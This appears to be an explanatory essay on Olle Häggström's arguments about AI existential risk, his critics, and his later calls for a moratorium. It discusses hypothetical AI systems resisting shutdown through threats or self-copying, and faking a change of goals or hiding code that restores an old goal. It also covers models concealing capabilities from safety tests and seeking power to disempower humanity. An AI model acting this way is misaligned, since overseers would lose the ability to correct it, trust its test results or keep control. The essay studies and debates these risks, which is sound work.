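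Karlsson criticizes the model's reliance on Moore's law. Häggström himself warns that Moore's law and similar trends are "no more than nice pieces of curve-fitting" and that physical limits must eventually end them (p. 97). Yet he bases the toy model on Moore's law eleven pages later, and also lists the law among the data that make the study of an intelligence explosion scientific (p. 152). Karlsson calls this a contradiction, which isn't quite right, because a trend can be evidence without being a law of nature. His better point is that chip companies used Moore's law as a target, so the steady pace of progress partly reflects their planning and is weaker evidence of how hard the research was.

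Häggström had anticipated this in 2013, when he wrote that it may be a "pedagogical mistake" to introduce the subject with the toy model, because an intelligent reader can easily refute the model and conclude that the whole idea has collapsed. He still used it in the book. By then Yudkowsky had distanced himself from the original 1996 version and thought better software was more likely than better chips to cause an intelligence explosion. An AI might not need to invent faster hardware if it could take over poorly protected computers on the internet.

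These arguments do not establish how likely an intelligence explosion is. The mathematician David Sumpter argued on Häggström's blog in 2013 that engineers could not yet build a robot that stays on its feet in a gust of wind, and that an intelligence explosion is a far greater task. Häggström (2013), in *No nonsense*, replied that a much harder task need not be much less probable. For example, he put his chance of running the first 500 metres of a half marathon at 99.5 percent and his chance of finishing at 97 percent. He called himself agnostic about the probability of an explosion. In the book he acknowledges that most experts find the idea unrealistic (p. 123), though according to Bergström he later added that most of them had never given it serious thought. If so, respondents to the surveys he cites in favour of AGI may also have given their answers little thought.

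### Paperclips and happiness

A very capable machine is dangerous only if it does something people don't want. Häggström distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach a final goal. In Bergström's summary of Häggström's account, the programmer supplies the machine's final goal, which then stays the same, and the machine chooses its own instrumental goals (pp. 114–116).

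The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky defends it by describing how an engineer could build an agent whose goal is to make paperclips. If a machine can work out which actions would lead to the most paperclips, the engineer need only connect the answer to its motors. The better the machine is at working out those actions, the more powerful the agent. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as survival and self-improvement. Häggström returned to both theses in later papers.

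Bostrom's paperclip maximizer shows how they combine (p. 116). Somebody gives an AGI the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It improves itself repeatedly, because a more intelligent machine will make more of them, until it can turn the whole Earth, and perhaps the universe, into paperclips. It would have reason to kill people even without any hostility toward them, because their atoms are useful and they would try to stop it.

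A goal that sounds benevolent may be no safer. Häggström's other example is a machine that maximizes happiness, counting suffering as negative. If the world contains 60 units of pleasure and 100 of suffering, the total is −40, and the machine can raise it to zero by killing every creature that can feel anything. A world full of happy creatures would score even better, so the machine would settle for extermination only if it found no way to get the total above zero. But its goal gives it no reason to spare the creatures alive now.

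Karlsson finds the paperclip story absurd because any reasonable programmer would give the machine a daily quota and let it rest once the quota was met. A quota would remove the reason to use up the planet, but a machine with the goal of meeting its quota every day would still have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. And many goals that people would really give an AI, such as making money or curing diseases, have no obvious quota.

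Karlsson also objects that intelligent beings change their goals. An AGI that guards nuclear missiles might decide that they are a dumb idea and shoot them into space. In a reply that Karlsson quotes, Häggström argues that a machine must judge any change of goal by the goal it already has. A paperclip maximizer considering a switch to human welfare would keep its goal, because that would lead to more paperclips. Karlsson answers that millions of people have changed their goals, and Bergström doubts that people have any final goals at all. If they are right about people, and they may well be, then intelligence doesn't require a fixed final goal, and Häggström's reply applies only to machines that judge every change by such a goal. But this is not very reassuring, since a machine whose goals drift could end up with worse ones.

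Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the most careful criticism of this part of the argument. He accepts that power would help agents reach many different goals, but argues that they won't necessarily pursue it regardless of the consequences. He could use more money, for example, but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. An AI would cause a catastrophe only if it wanted power so much, or cared so little about the consequences, that it was willing to permanently disempower humanity. In his view, an AI with slightly wrong values, such as one that cares a little too much about green tea, would not do that.

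One reason to fear worse is that people cannot write down everything they care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everybody tumours to test treatments. Thorstad answers that language models already understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would consider this plan, and it refused for the right moral reasons. This shows that the model knows what people want, but not how it would act. Under the orthogonality thesis, a machine could know what people want and still pursue something else.

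Thorstad also challenges a mathematical version of the argument, published by Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. They model an agent that moves between states, each with some reward. The agent can never leave the shutdown state, so shutting down leads to only one future, while staying on leads to many. If the rewards are shuffled among the states, the best future will usually be one in which the agent stays on. In that sense, most possible sets of values favour avoiding shutdown.

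Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large cluster of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep for ever. If Dreamland is large enough, the same method of counting implies that most possible agents would go there and stay. Either this is an easy way to make AI safe, or the count provides little evidence about real agents. He adds that training doesn't shuffle values at random. Most rearrangements of his own values might lead him to rob an old lady instead of helping her across the street, but he was never close to having such values.

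This is a strong reply to anyone who infers danger from the number of possible goals. It makes the risk depend on how well training works, which the two theses don't settle. But Thorstad's standard is stricter than necessary. He asks for an argument that a wide range of agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, when one successful agent would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The off switch

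Häggström thinks it terribly naive to expect to control a superintelligence. He suggests that it could stop people from unplugging it by threatening them with horrible punishments (pp. 114–115). Bergström is unconvinced, because the machine couldn't carry out its threats once unplugged. That is true if it runs on only one computer, but a machine that had already copied itself to others could still carry them out. It might also never need to make threats. As Thorstad notes, a system that aimed to disempower humanity would gain little by saying so, and it could behave well until people could no longer switch it off.

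Bergström also observes that a prisoner can be much more intelligent than the guard and still be under the guard's control. But a prison works partly because the guards don't need the prisoner's advice. People would build a superintelligence for its designs, plans and computer code, and each time they used one of these, they would give the machine some influence on the outside world. They could make it safer by ignoring most of what it produced, but then there would be little point in building it. Bergström says he doesn't know how to rule out that a robot could run amok by modifying itself or building dangerous new robots, but he thinks dangerous machines are nothing new.

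### Searle's objection

The philosopher John Searle rejects the scenario because he thinks computers have no minds. In his best-known thought experiment, Searle sits in a room and receives slips of paper with Chinese writing. He doesn't know the language, but an English rule book tells him which characters to hand back, and people outside think he understands Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer, which also only follows rules, understands nothing. He argues that even if he memorized the book, he still wouldn't know what the characters meant.

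Häggström replies in the book that Searle would then have a kind of split personality, one half of which knows Chinese (p. 71). Bergström sides with Searle. He says that if a grandmaster told him every move to make, nobody would conclude that half of him played chess like a grandmaster. The comparison is a little unfair, because the grandmaster is a separate person who understands chess, while the room contains nobody else who understands Chinese. In 2022 Häggström clarified that he had no firm view on whether the Chinese-speaking half would be conscious, and had meant only that Searle cannot rule it out.

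Whether computers can have real desires may not matter for humanity's safety. In 2014 Searle wrote that superintelligent computers will not set out to destroy us, because "the machinery has no beliefs, desires and motivations". In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, Häggström accepts for the sake of argument that computers lack real desires. But Searle concedes that a computer could in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Häggström argues that such a computer would contain something that plays the part of a desire and leads to the same behaviour, which he calls a "z-desire", with z for zombie.

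Häggström's everyday example is a chess program that plays many fast games against itself and adjusts its own settings in favour of whatever wins. It may come to value positions with both rooks on the c-file and start moving them there, although no programmer told it to. Searle would call this a z-desire, but the program would still move the rooks. The example shows that a machine can acquire instrumental goals that nobody gave it, whether or not it feels anything. It doesn't show that a machine would come to want people dead, which depends on its final goal and on what else it values. Häggström writes that if a paperclip maximizer formed the z-desire to wipe out humanity, people would find "very little comfort" in the fact that it was not a real desire.

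## How Häggström's view of AI changed after 2016, and what he has argued for since

The book's argument about superintelligence relies on the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses. Häggström calls these theses the Omohundro–Bostrom framework, after Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, who developed it. Between 2019 and 2021 he wrote three papers on whether the framework holds, one of them with co-authors. In the same years he came to think that superintelligent machines could arrive much sooner than he had assumed.

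### Testing the theory of AI goals

In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), a paper in the journal *Foresight*, Häggström looked for weaknesses in four places, including goals that refer to the agent itself. A superintelligence whose final goal is to be stupid, an example of Bostrom's, would not remain a superintelligence for long. Another was physics. The physicist Max Tegmark had argued in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that because everything is an arrangement of elementary particles, it may be even harder than it looks to build an AI that safeguards human values. A goal can also stop making sense when the machine learns more about the world. It is unclear what a machine built to get as many souls as possible into heaven would do if it discovered that there is no heaven.

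Häggström also considered whether a sufficiently intelligent machine might discover objective moral truths and act on them. His last challenge was that human beings often don't seem to know what their final goals are. Bergström had raised this doubt about the book, and Häggström thanks him for advice in the acknowledgements.

Häggström judged these criticisms "far from conclusive", but thought they called for caution about any prediction drawn from the framework. He kept it mainly because there was no other framework for predicting what a superintelligence would want, which justifies more work on it but gives little reason to believe it.

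The next paper contains a more specific objection to the book's account, in which a machine judges any change of goal by the goal it already has and therefore keeps that goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), the economist James Miller, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Häggström show that the same reasoning can lead a machine to change its goal.

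In one of their examples, an AGI wants help from a woman called Alice. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that it wants only paperclips and can make 100 of them if she helps but none if she doesn't. It promises her a reward that would leave it with 90. But once she has helped, it would have more paperclips if it kept the reward, so it would break the promise. Alice foresees this and refuses to help, so the AGI makes no paperclips.

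Now suppose the machine can rewrite its own goal, in a way Alice can check, so that it would rather lose 10 paperclips than break a promise. Alice then helps, and the machine gives her the 10 paperclips it promised and keeps 90. Under its original goal, 90 paperclips are better than none, so the machine makes the change, and paperclips are then no longer its only goal.

A less intelligent machine might never work this out and would keep its old goal, so here the goal depends on the level of intelligence. This is a counterexample to the strong version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal in every environment. A machine clever enough to see the advantage will not stay a pure paperclip maximizer while it needs Alice's help. The weak version, which holds only that each combination is possible in some environment,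 survives because a machine that needs nobody's help has no reason to change. The paper's title gained the word "strong" when it was published in the journal *Philosophies*.

For human safety, the weak version is the more important one. A superintelligence far more powerful than anyone else would be in an environment where its goals stay the same. Before then it might need people's trust, and the paper opens with a story in which a young AGI starts to care about its programmers so that they won't turn it off. But this works only if the programmers can read its goals. The machine would serve its old goal even better if it could fake the change, or hide code that later restores that goal. Miller and colleagues also imagine many evenly matched AGIs competing so fiercely that they would give up almost all their original goals to survive, which would not be reassuring for humans.

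In the third paper, *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström replies to the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon. They had argued that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that a superintelligence would escape human control concerns general intelligence, which includes the ability to reason about ethics. The orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach whatever goals one has. A machine with general intelligence, they thought, would realize that killing everyone to make paperclips is wrong and would choose a better goal.

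Häggström answers that all intelligence is instrumental, and that a machine can understand an ethical statement without accepting it. He uses Müller and Cannon's own example of a superintelligence that only wants to win at the board game Go. It can consider the statement that killing all humans has "negative utility". If utility means games won, the statement is false, and a more intelligent machine is better at rejecting false statements. If utility refers to suffering, the machine can agree that the statement is true without changing what it does.

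His answer to the evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors is weaker. Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximizer couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems is a worthier goal. Häggström replied that if it switched for that reason, maximizing paperclips was never really its final goal. He concedes "a bit of circularity" here. His reply makes the thesis true by definition and leaves open whether anyone will build a machine with such a fixed goal.

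He does allow that a paperclip maximizer could change its goal under pressure. A stronger AI could threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal, and offer in return to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips the size of Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximizer would accept because doing so would lead to more paperclips than refusing.

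Häggström also takes seriously what he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. It requires that an objective morality exists, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and that discovering it compels the agent to obey. He is sceptical, but grants that if all this is true, most of his reply fails. Even then people might not be safe, because if pleasure is the only thing that matters morally, the machine might have a duty to turn human brains into something that feels more of it.

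He concludes that the risk remains above zero. In a footnote, he acknowledges that this is a weak claim and puts the probability of an AI-related existential catastrophe in the next 100 years near the 10 percent suggested by Toby Ord.

### From decades to years

When Häggström wrote *Here Be Dragons*, he believed the decisive transition to advanced AI was probably decades away, which made the subject feel "somewhat abstract". He writes in *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"* (2025) that his AI timelines gradually shrank from about 2019. In early 2023 he came into contact with Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, and finally realized he had to take seriously timelines measured in years. He thinks parts of the book have aged reasonably well, but that its AI chapter is "very much out of date". He refers readers instead to his February 2025 essay *Our AI future and the need to stop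 the bear*.

*Tänkande maskiner* ("Thinking Machines"), a 2021 book in Swedish about AI, came between the two. In that book and the bear essay, he responds at length to people who think that superhuman AI is impossible or would never want to harm anyone. *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (Häggström, 2026) gives short versions of both answers. He answers the objection that language models only predict the next word, or only multiply matrices, by pointing out that a brain consists of particles that mindlessly bump into one another. This defeats the objection but doesn't show that language models will become superintelligent. He tells those who expect an intelligent machine to be kind that it may know what people value without sharing those values. He adds that humans, the most intelligent species so far, keep pigs and chickens in factory farms.

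By May 2025, Häggström no longer ranked AI alongside the other dangers. In a lecture in Lund, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, Häggström (2025) called it the greatest and most urgent question facing humanity, ahead of climate change. Part of his evidence came from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. METR had found that the length of software tasks AI could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had grown from a few seconds in 2019 to about an hour, doubling every seven months on average. If the trend held, AI would manage tasks of about eleven hours in two years and almost a full working week in three. Häggström warned that such curve-fitting is very uncertain, much as he had warned about Moore's law in the book.

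He also discussed *AI 2027*, a forecast by Kokotajlo and four others. In their scenario, AI matches the best humans at AI research during 2027, companies put hundreds of thousands of copies to work, and superintelligence follows within months. The scenario has two endings, and in one humanity is extinct by 2030.

In the lecture, Häggström also describes a danger that doesn't require a hostile machine. After Kasparov lost to Deep Blue, he promoted a form of chess in which human players could consult a computer. For years, human and computer together beat the computer alone, but by the late 2010s the human had nothing to add. Häggström cites a study in *Nature* in which doctors who used an AI system diagnosed patients less accurately than the system did alone. If this becomes common, competition will push companies to remove people from one decision after another, until nobody is steering society.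 Researchers call this gradual disempowerment. It depends mostly on what employers and customers want, rather than on a machine's goals as in the paperclip story.

Häggström now also doubts the concept of AGI, and admits that he contributed to its overuse. He thinks the concept encourages people to dismiss AI whenever a system fails at something simple. He is concerned with whether AI becomes good enough at the skills needed to take power, such as persuasion and programming, which he thinks could happen before it can tie a shoelace.

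### The taxi and the bridge

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) opens with a thought experiment. You are in a taxi with your two closest relatives when a drawbridge ahead begins to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. You would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, deciding whether to release a new model.

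He acknowledges that the cases differ. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, and a new model could do far more good than saving five minutes, though it could also kill eight billion people. Unlike AI developers, the driver asks the passengers first. Häggström thinks these differences strengthen the case for restraint, but the size of the benefits counts against restraint. Many people would, for example, tell the driver to jump if a passenger were bleeding to death and the hospital were on the other side.

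The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reasons somewhat like this. He would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from AI, because so much else threatens humanity and AI might help. Aaronson calls the highest risk a person would accept their Faust parameter. Häggström won't name his own, but says it is far below the present risk, which he puts "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". He also warns against applying such a limit to each release separately, because if every new model carries a 2 percent risk, humanity's chance of surviving 35 of them is slightly below one half.

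In the 2016 book, Häggström discussed at length how much the lives of future people should count. In the essay, he is still sympathetic to that line of thought but now regards it as an "impractical detour", because an AI might kill everyone now alive by 2030. His case therefore depends much less on Parfit's comparison and on whether it matters that people who might have existed never do, and more on the possibility that dangerous AI will arrive soon.

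Most of his criticism of the companies concerns the tests they run before releasing a model. Under the first version of its testing rules, OpenAI rated each model on cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, and took the worst of the four ratings as the overall risk. Häggström sees three faults in such testing. No finite number of tests can cover everything a model will meet in use. A model clever enough to notice a test might hide what it can do. And the testers have to use the model before anyone knows whether it is safe, which is a problem if it is dangerously good at manipulating people.

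He calls the procedure circular and, "strictly speaking, useless", because the results have value only if the model isn't deceiving the testers. That goes too far. A deceptive model would make reassuring results unreliable, but the company still learns something important if a model shows in a test that it can help build a weapon.

Häggström thinks the heads of these companies probably know about the danger, since Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the risk at 10 to 25 percent. He thinks they tell themselves that somebody else would build superintelligence anyway, or that their own company can be trusted with it more than its rivals can.

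### What he wants governments to do

Häggström's only institutional proposal in the book was an advisory body somewhat like the IPCC. He now wants strict regulation, first in the United States, where the leading companies are, and soon afterwards through binding international agreements. The aim is to stop the development of the most powerful systems and give researchers time to work on AI alignment, making sure that an AI's goals are compatible with human welfare.

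Häggström's May 2026 post *How humanity could survive the AI crisis* describes three ways to avoid a catastrophe. Some technical obstacle could halt progress before AI can overpower humanity. Alignment could prove much easier than expected. Or governments could impose a moratorium, permanently or until someone can guarantee that continuing is safe. He thinks each is possible but that only the moratorium is a matter of choice, so he asks its opponents to say how much they are counting on the other two.

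Häggström dismisses the objection that a moratorium is impossible as "fatalistic and self-fulfilling crap". He is right that nobody has seriously tried, but in 2016 he himself thought that halting progress in general was unrealistic. Stopping one technology is a more modest aim, though this one is exceptionally lucrative. In the Lund lecture he spoke more openly about the obstacles, including the race between the United States and China. He sees hope in opinion polls showing public opposition to superhuman AI.

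Häggström would oppose letting the companies proceed even if alignment were solved. Somebody could still use an obedient superintelligence to take power, and he doubts that anyone has shown how life would keep its meaning if machines did everything. He wants such questions decided democratically, but he doesn't want each individual to have a veto, because that would make almost any large project impossible.

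Häggström has argued much of this case in Sweden, where he is also affiliated with the Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm. During the 2026 election campaign, he and Anders Ådahl, a Centre Party member of parliament, publicly discussed why the campaign had featured so little about AI, as announced in Chalmers' *Politiken möter vetenskapen* (2026). That November the Norwegian weekly *Morgenbladet* published a six-page profile of him. Its opening, which Häggström reproduces in *Porträtterad i Morgenbladet* (2026), describes him as one of the few people in Scandinavia to have worked on the threat from AI for so long or so intensely.

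### The toy model returns

On 5 November 2026, METR published a report on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, summarized the result as a roughly 70 percent increase in the rate of progress. Häggström (2026) responded in *Crunch time is now more than ever* by calling for the emergency brakes "pretty much immediately".

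He quotes a calculation by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra that closely resembles the toy model in his book. Cotra rounds the increase up to a doubling, which had taken about a year's worth of progress. At the new speed, the next doubling would take six months, the one after that three months, then six weeks, and so on, with the intervals adding up to one year. Cotra's calculation starts from a measurement of AI research, whereas the toy model started from Moore's law.

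Cotra calls the calculation naive, though, and expects progress to reach a ceiling eventually, even if a very distant one. As in the toy model, the result also depends on every doubling taking the same amount of work. If each took twice as much as the last, the rate of progress would still double every six months, but the intervals would stop shrinking. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's report, which makes it harder for outsiders to check the figure used in the calculation.

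On 17 November, in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, Häggström (2026) repeated his statement from the week before that "monumentally transformative things may well happen within months rather than years", but added that nothing is certain. He often has to explain that he is warning of a risk, not predicting the end of the world, a distinction he says anyone who buys fire insurance understands.

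### Why three Chalmers mathematicians gave the highest figures

On 11 November 2026, the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* published a survey in which the reporter Henning Eklund asked some 50 researchers for their P(doom). He defined it as the probability that, before 2050, advanced AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent and serious loss of human control over the future. The answers varied enormously. The three highest came from mathematicians at Chalmers: Torbjörn Lundh, Johan Wästlund and Häggström. Eklund asked them why, and Häggström (2026) published their replies in *Tre svar på frågan om matematiker är mer benägna än andra*.

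Häggström's explanation is about computer scientists, and he doesn't claim that mathematicians see more clearly than other people. AI research went through two slumps, known as the AI winters, in 1974–1980 and 1987–1993, when funding dried up after researchers had promised too much. He thinks this left a taboo against speculating about future AI, strongest in the computer science departments where the work had been done. People who refuse to discuss anything more advanced than today's AI can easily start to assume that progress is about to stop. Häggström admits that his evidence is anecdotal. Computer scientists might also give lower figures because they know more about how these systems fail.

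Wästlund doesn't rule out that the three have influenced one another, although they seldom meet in the coffee room, but he mainly credits a mathematical way of thinking. As a teenager in the 1980s, he wrote a short program to play five-in-a-row. It scored every empty square and chose the highest-scoring one, without looking ahead, yet it surprised him and his classmates, who felt it must be planning. Later he experimented with simple artificial worlds in which patterns copied themselves until they filled the screen. Mathematicians had proved long before that machines can in principle reproduce, and Wästlund fears an ecosystem of robots that maintains itself and builds more robots.

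The list has about 50 respondents, so three colleagues at the top of it are weak evidence about mathematicians in general. The figures are also hard to interpret. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that there is no scientific way to work out the odds, and in *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) the economist Tim Harford treats such estimates as numbers made up to avoid a complicated question.

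Panagiotis Papapetrou of Stockholm University answered zero. According to Eklund, his reason was that nobody had clearly shown that AI systems can deliberately evade safeguards, hide their intentions or act beyond human control. Häggström thinks an incident that summer involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, had shown that they can. He also objects to the logic, since a football team that hasn't shown it can beat its next opponent still has some chance of winning. In *Svensk professor om AI-risken* (Söderlund, 2026), a Swedish professor gives a more defensible version of the low estimate, calling the risk low but saying it cannot be excluded.

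In his May 2026 post, Häggström grants a point that forms part of a stronger case for a low figure: exponential growth tends to level off sooner or later, and this could happen before AI is able to overpower humanity. He sees no strong reason to expect growth to level off soon, but someone who does can accept the rest of his argument and still consider the risk before 2050 low.

The high figures from Chalmers may also be partly due to the subject. Proofs can be checked, so mathematicians may see AI at its best, and in May 2026 Häggström was already writing about a paradigm shift in his field. If AI does less well where answers are hard to check, mathematicians may be overestimating how soon it could outmanoeuvre governments. Häggström would presumably reply that AI doesn't need to be good at everything to take power. Programming is also fairly easy to check, and it is the skill AI would use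 to improve itself.
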